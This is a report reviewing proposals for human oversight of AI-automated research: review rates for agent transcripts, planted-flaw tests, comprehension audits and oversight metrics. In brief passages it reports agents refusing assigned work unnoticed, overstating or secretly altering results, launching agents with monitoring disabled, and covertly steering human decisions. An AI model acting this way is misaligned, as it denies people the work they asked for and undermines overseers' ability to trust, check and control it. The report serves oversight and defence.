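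Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer but other people can't. Non-experts would judge specialised research with AI help, and the experts' answers would show whether the help had worked. They also suggest having one team use a model to hide errors in papers and another team try to find them with its own AI help. To reduce the number of correlated results, they propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. Accurate predictions would show that the new studies had preserved those conclusions, but not that the conclusions were right.

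## Keeping human understanding and review of AI research

Better methods for judging AI research help only if people use them, and safety staff at the leading AI companies read very little of what AI agents do.

### How much people read

Pistillo and colleagues estimate how much agent activity at Anthropic gets a safety review from a person. AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful. That is one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 transcripts a week, or 0.05% of the number flagged and one in every one to two million overall.

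Anthropic doesn't publish the total, so Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from two of its publications. The flag rate comes from the September post that introduced the R&D Automation Index, and the 50 reviews come from the August 2026 risk report. A blog post on the risk report, ai.rud.is (2026), gives the same number of reviews and explains that, after flagging, a second filter removes false alarms and researchers who work on controlling untrustworthy models read what remains.

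The estimate is rough. According to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), the risk report covers events only up to 15 July, so the two publications may describe different periods. The figures also cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, people would still read no more than one transcript in 100,000. Pistillo and colleagues infer that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions at OpenAI go forward for review.

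These reviews are meant to find misbehaviour, and they are done in addition to ordinary checking. A researcher who asks an agent for an experiment will usually look at the result, but that check can also fail. Webull reports that in one case Anthropic disclosed, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

### Suspicious transcripts and random ones

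The 50 transcripts are not a random sample, which is sensible when problems are rare. Suppose that in one week, 1,000 of 50 million transcripts show an agent secretly altering an experiment, and the monitor flags 100,000 transcripts, including 900 of those 1,000. If people read 50 of the 50 million at random, they would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing any of the 1,000. Among the flagged transcripts, nearly one in a hundred is a real case, and a good second filter would raise that share further.

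This approach can't show how many cases the monitor missed. In the example, the monitor missed 100 cases among almost 50 million unflagged transcripts. People would have to read about 1.5 million of those transcripts, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

Reading a random sample of transcripts works much better for finding common problems than rare ones. If agents overstate their results in 5% of sessions, 50 random transcripts have a 92% chance of including an example. Anthropic could therefore learn a good deal by having people read another 50 transcripts a week, chosen at random rather than by an AI system.

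Companies can measure how often reviewers miss rare problems by planting some. Pistillo and colleagues propose hiding flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change that gives an intruder a way in, and counting how many both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has planted failures to test monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has an interest in recommending more such tests. The recommendation is still good, because neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step or of the AI summaries that precede it.

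The results would probably be too favourable, since people are more careful when they suspect a test. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than the ones agents produce by themselves.

Catching a problem is also less useful if the agent keeps working while people respond. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. They want companies to report all three delays. A sudden rise in flags could make the delays much longer. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, though staff would presumably work faster in an emergency.

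### Examining the researchers

A monitor can find misbehaviour without anyone understanding the research. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose examining researchers on their understanding of the work. They cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at debugging and were not significantly faster on average. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

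A comprehension audit covers one contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs and that some person or team is accountable for. A contribution might be a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions, and it might involve hundreds of agent runs. Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or new, or because people seem to have paid them little attention.

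The auditors study the code, results and decision records before they tell the team. If the records show that people understood the work, or if the risk is low, the auditors can skip the audit and write a short report explaining why. They can't skip the audit for contributions they picked at random.

Otherwise, the team gets short notice of a meeting that resembles an oral thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also say if they learned an answer only after approving the work. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The depth of understanding auditors expect varies by subject.

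| Depth | What it applies to | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, the behaviour of the code and the team's decisions | What happens to the results if a training run crashes? |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results | How did you calculate this score, and did anything look odd? |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | Why did this training make the model more sycophantic? |

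For questions of the last kind, the auditors expect no more than the field as a whole knows.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional team whose software trains many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where the code does this, a colleague opens it and finds that it fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the finished runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every code change and the automated tests had passed.

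The example shows why auditors need to ask follow-up questions, but it isn't evidence that real audits would find such faults, because Claude Fable generated the scenario and the researchers edited it. Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company.

### Grades, appeals and halts

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes certain gaps by a deadline, or fail. A team fails if it has one critical gap or a pattern of smaller gaps in an important part of the work. If a gap exists because a colleague recently left, the team normally gets a conditional pass and time to relearn the work.

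Team members see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. They can then appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that the team can't use the appeal to gain time to study. Any restrictions stay in force until the board decides.

After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution. The company must pause every release that depends on it, including internal ones, until the team shows that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no discipline, so they have less reason to bluff.

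This automatic halt is the main difference between comprehension audits and most other proposals for monitoring automated research. It is also the part a company under competitive pressure is most likely to weaken. A company that adopted the rule voluntarily may abandon it the first time a failed audit delays an important model.

### How many audits are enough

If a share p of all contributions is poorly understood, the chance that n random audits include at least one of them is:

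chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each audit has a 5% chance of encountering a case of poor understanding, 59 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming auditors always recognise it. If they recognise it 80% of the time, they need 74 audits for the same chance.

Finding one case is much easier than measuring how common such cases are. If 3 of the 59 teams failed, the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. If none failed, it could still be as high as about 5%. Random audits are unlikely to find a rare but serious gap, so auditors also need to target the most important work. If only one contribution in 1,000 is poorly understood, 59 random audits have about a 6% chance of including one.

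Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one in ten contributions would fail. They estimate that two auditors could do this in about three months, with around 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting setting up access and training the auditors. At the same rate, 59 audits would take about seven months, 2,700 auditor hours and 400 staff hours.

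The staff time is trivial for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. Auditors are harder to find, because they need to know as much as the specialists they question but have no stake in the answers. The biggest drawback would be the delay to a release after a failure. The pilot would not measure this delay because its results would not be binding.

### Review comments in open-source projects

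Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are paying less attention to code. In 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, they counted how often someone other than the author reviewed a change before or shortly after the project accepted it. They also counted reviewers' comments on the changes that people had reviewed. The table compares March 2024, before coding agents were common, with June 2026.

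| Type of change | Reviewed, March 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, March 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 78% | 79% | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | None found | 71% | None found | 1.4 |
| From very high-volume accounts | 48% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The fall in comments is the most reliable result because it also appears among projects that were active throughout the study. The fall in reviews for high-volume accounts is less reliable, since people in those projects still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026. The gap between changes with and without AI also disappears when the researchers give more weight to projects with more regular contributors.

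Reviewers may be doing at least as much work as before, even though they write fewer comments per line of code. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If comments per line fell by slightly more than half, reviewers wrote about 30% more comments per contributor. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different groups, but it suggests that reviewers are spreading their attention over much more code.

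Comments are also an imperfect proxy for understanding, since a reviewer may understand a simple change and have nothing to say about it. The line counts include automatically generated files, and open-source projects may differ from the companies' internal work. Bodkin and colleagues accept that such measures can't show whether people understand the code, and suggest that auditors use them only to decide where to look.

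### Understanding a study and getting it right

A researcher can understand a study thoroughly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In a second fictional case, an engineer finds that a model's score on one benchmark swung by six points. The engineer repeats the test on another machine, gets a normal result and reports only that one. When asked to justify leaving out the first result, the engineer admits to having no good reason. The team passes the audit because the engineer knows what was done and sees the flaw when the auditor points it out.

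Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits so that errors of scientific judgement lead to recommendations, not failures. A failure therefore always means a lack of understanding, and researchers have less reason to hide their mistakes. This is sensible, but a company could pass every audit and still be wrong about whether its model is safe. The audits are also least demanding about why a model behaves as it does, which is often what a safety decision depends on. Researchers still need held-out tests, and other people still need to repeat the experiments.

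Teams could also try to beat the audit by studying intensively once they get notice, or by having an AI system explain the work to whoever will attend. The short notice makes this harder, and auditors can insist that particular people come. The best defence is probably the kind of question the fictional team failed, where someone has to find the answer in the code. But auditors may also use AI to prepare. If Claude wrote the code, briefed the team and helped the auditors understand it, both sides could share its mistake and fail to notice it.

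### The gap between the oversight needed and achieved

An audit examines one contribution at a time, whereas *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures for tracking a whole company. By the paper's definition, people have oversight of research when they understand it and use that understanding to control it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets.

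The gap between how much human review AI research needs and how much it gets can widen when agents produce more work, make more mistakes or take part in more important decisions. It also widens if a company employs fewer researchers, or if those who remain lose touch with the details. But AI can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept.

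One of the most direct ways to measure human review is to record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated work and what defects came to light later. Suppose agents produce 1,000 code changes in a month, and 5% have a defect. People review 800 of the changes and catch three quarters of the defects in them, so 30 defects are caught and 20 get through. A year later, the agents produce 4,000 changes a month and only 3% have a defect, but people still review 800. They now catch 18 defects, and 102 get through. That is about five times as many as before, even though the agents have improved and the reviewers are working just as hard.

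Real figures would be harder to interpret. People can usually agree on what counts as a bug in a program, but not always on what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and those defects may take years to emerge. Companies may also review their riskiest work most closely, so the reviewed work could contain more defects than the rest even if review is effective.

Bodkin and colleagues object that measures like these don't tell a company when to stop. Chan and colleagues track whether the gap is growing but don't set a limit for it, partly because people disagree about how much speed to give up for safety. Tracking the gap can still be useful, since a company could set its own limit in advance.

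Pistillo and colleagues propose a narrower set of measures for a reporting standard. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, to develop the standard. They focus on review and decision-making because they think counts of code and agent hours are no longer informative.

| Question | Chan and colleagues | Pistillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
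| Do the checks work? | Share of deliberate sabotage by a test model that the company's oversight systems catch | Share of planted flaws that both monitors and people miss |
| Are they fast enough? | Time until someone finds a defect | Time from an agent's action to a flag, a review and a fix |
| Who makes the important decisions? | Survey of AI's part in each major decision | List of decisions that only people may make, and any breaches |
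| What can agents do without asking? | List of permitted actions | Computing power and other resources that agents can use freely |

The two proposals overlap a good deal, but they differ in how they test whether the checks work. Pistillo and colleagues count the failures of human reviewers as well as those of the monitors. This makes their test harder to run, but its results are closer to what the public needs to know. Both groups would let companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which is probably necessary because a detailed account of what monitors miss would help anyone trying to evade them.

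### Decisions that only people should make

Pistillo and colleagues use the term authorisation for approving decisions whose consequences would be severe or hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive training run or releasing a model. People at the leading companies still make these decisions, but the companies have not said clearly which ones people will always make. Anthropic has said only that it is considering a requirement for people to review and approve "certain decisions".

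Pistillo and colleagues include weakening the oversight of agents in their list of such decisions. They also cite an OpenAI report of agents that launched other agents with monitoring disabled. A written rule is therefore not enough. Companies need software that prevents agents from taking these actions, and a record of any attempts.

Even when a person signs off on a proposal, an AI system may have steered the decision. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic trial in which AI agents secretly favoured one option while advising people, who chose that option 86% of the time. People would have chosen some of the same options anyway, so the agents may have changed fewer decisions than that, but the result is still a reason to test the people who approve proposals. Companies could occasionally submit a deliberately flawed proposal and see whether anyone rejects it.

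As another safeguard, the person in charge could write down a preliminary decision, with reasons, before reading the agent's recommendation. Doing this for the few most important decisions would take little time and would show how often the agent changed the person's mind.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to employees' access. These evaluators could conduct comprehension audits, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

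There is little public evidence that the companies have kept these promises. Neither Bodkin and colleagues in October nor Pistillo and colleagues in November describe an evaluator who has started work under them. The nearest example is METR's investigation of the pace of research at Anthropic, which began in August, a month before the promises. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive independent assessment so far. But the redactions were heavy, and a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through.

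This kind of access still goes beyond what outside reviewers had before. For its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR saw five passages that were not public, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is generous by the standards of most industries, but a reviewer who works from documents has to know what to ask. An evaluator inside the company can open the logs, or notice that two engineers describe the same safeguard differently.

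Some information needs to stay out of public reports. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld details of simple ways to disable its monitoring so that they would not end up in search engines or in the data that trains future models. This is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy makes it more important that someone independent sees the details and checks that the company fixes the weaknesses.

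Evaluators can't easily be independent when a company can choose them and end their access. Even those who take no payment, like METR, may hesitate to publish something that would lead the company to cut them off. There are also only a few leading AI companies, so an evaluator that falls out with one of them can't easily replace it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favour a law that requires audits by accredited outsiders whom the company does not choose. In September, California's governor approved a law on independent verification organisations, which could eventually supply such auditors.

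Requiring every company to report the same figures would also be fairer to those that already disclose a lot. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic voluntarily revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. A company that says less avoids the scrutiny that such disclosures bring, even if its mistakes are worse.

Until then, outsiders can judge the September promises by asking who selects the evaluators, whether they can publish their conclusions without the company's approval, and whether the company can remove them before they finish.

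### Checks for research on society

Mistakes in a study of how AI affects jobs do harm when governments, employers or other researchers rely on it. Such a study usually involves no model release that an auditor could halt, so the most useful checks are those that let outsiders find and correct mistakes.

Open data is the simplest way to support outside review. Anthropic published the transcripts of its first 1,250 interviews, but it can't do the same with millions of private conversations. It could instead publish the exact instructions it gives its classifiers, along with the classifiers' measured error rates. It could also let outside researchers run their own classifiers on the conversations in a secure system that releases only totals.

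Preregistration means publishing the questions and the planned analysis before looking at the data. Agents make it more important because they make p-hacking much easier. For research that uses AI, the plan should also name the model version and define each category. A plan for the Anthropic Economic Index could also have required Anthropic to label a shared sample with both the old and new classifiers each time it switched. But preregistration doesn't fix a poor measure. Claude's guess at how long a task takes would be just as uncertain if Anthropic had announced in advance that it would use it.

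People with no stake in the result can replicate a study to test its measure as well as its analysis. A university team could repeat the interviews with human interviewers or another company's model, and include people who have given up AI or never used it. The team should start from the research question and devise its own categories before seeing Claude's, so that it doesn't inherit Claude's errors. Repeating every study this way would cost too much, so funders could start with those that governments are about to act on, such as forecasts of which occupations will need retraining.
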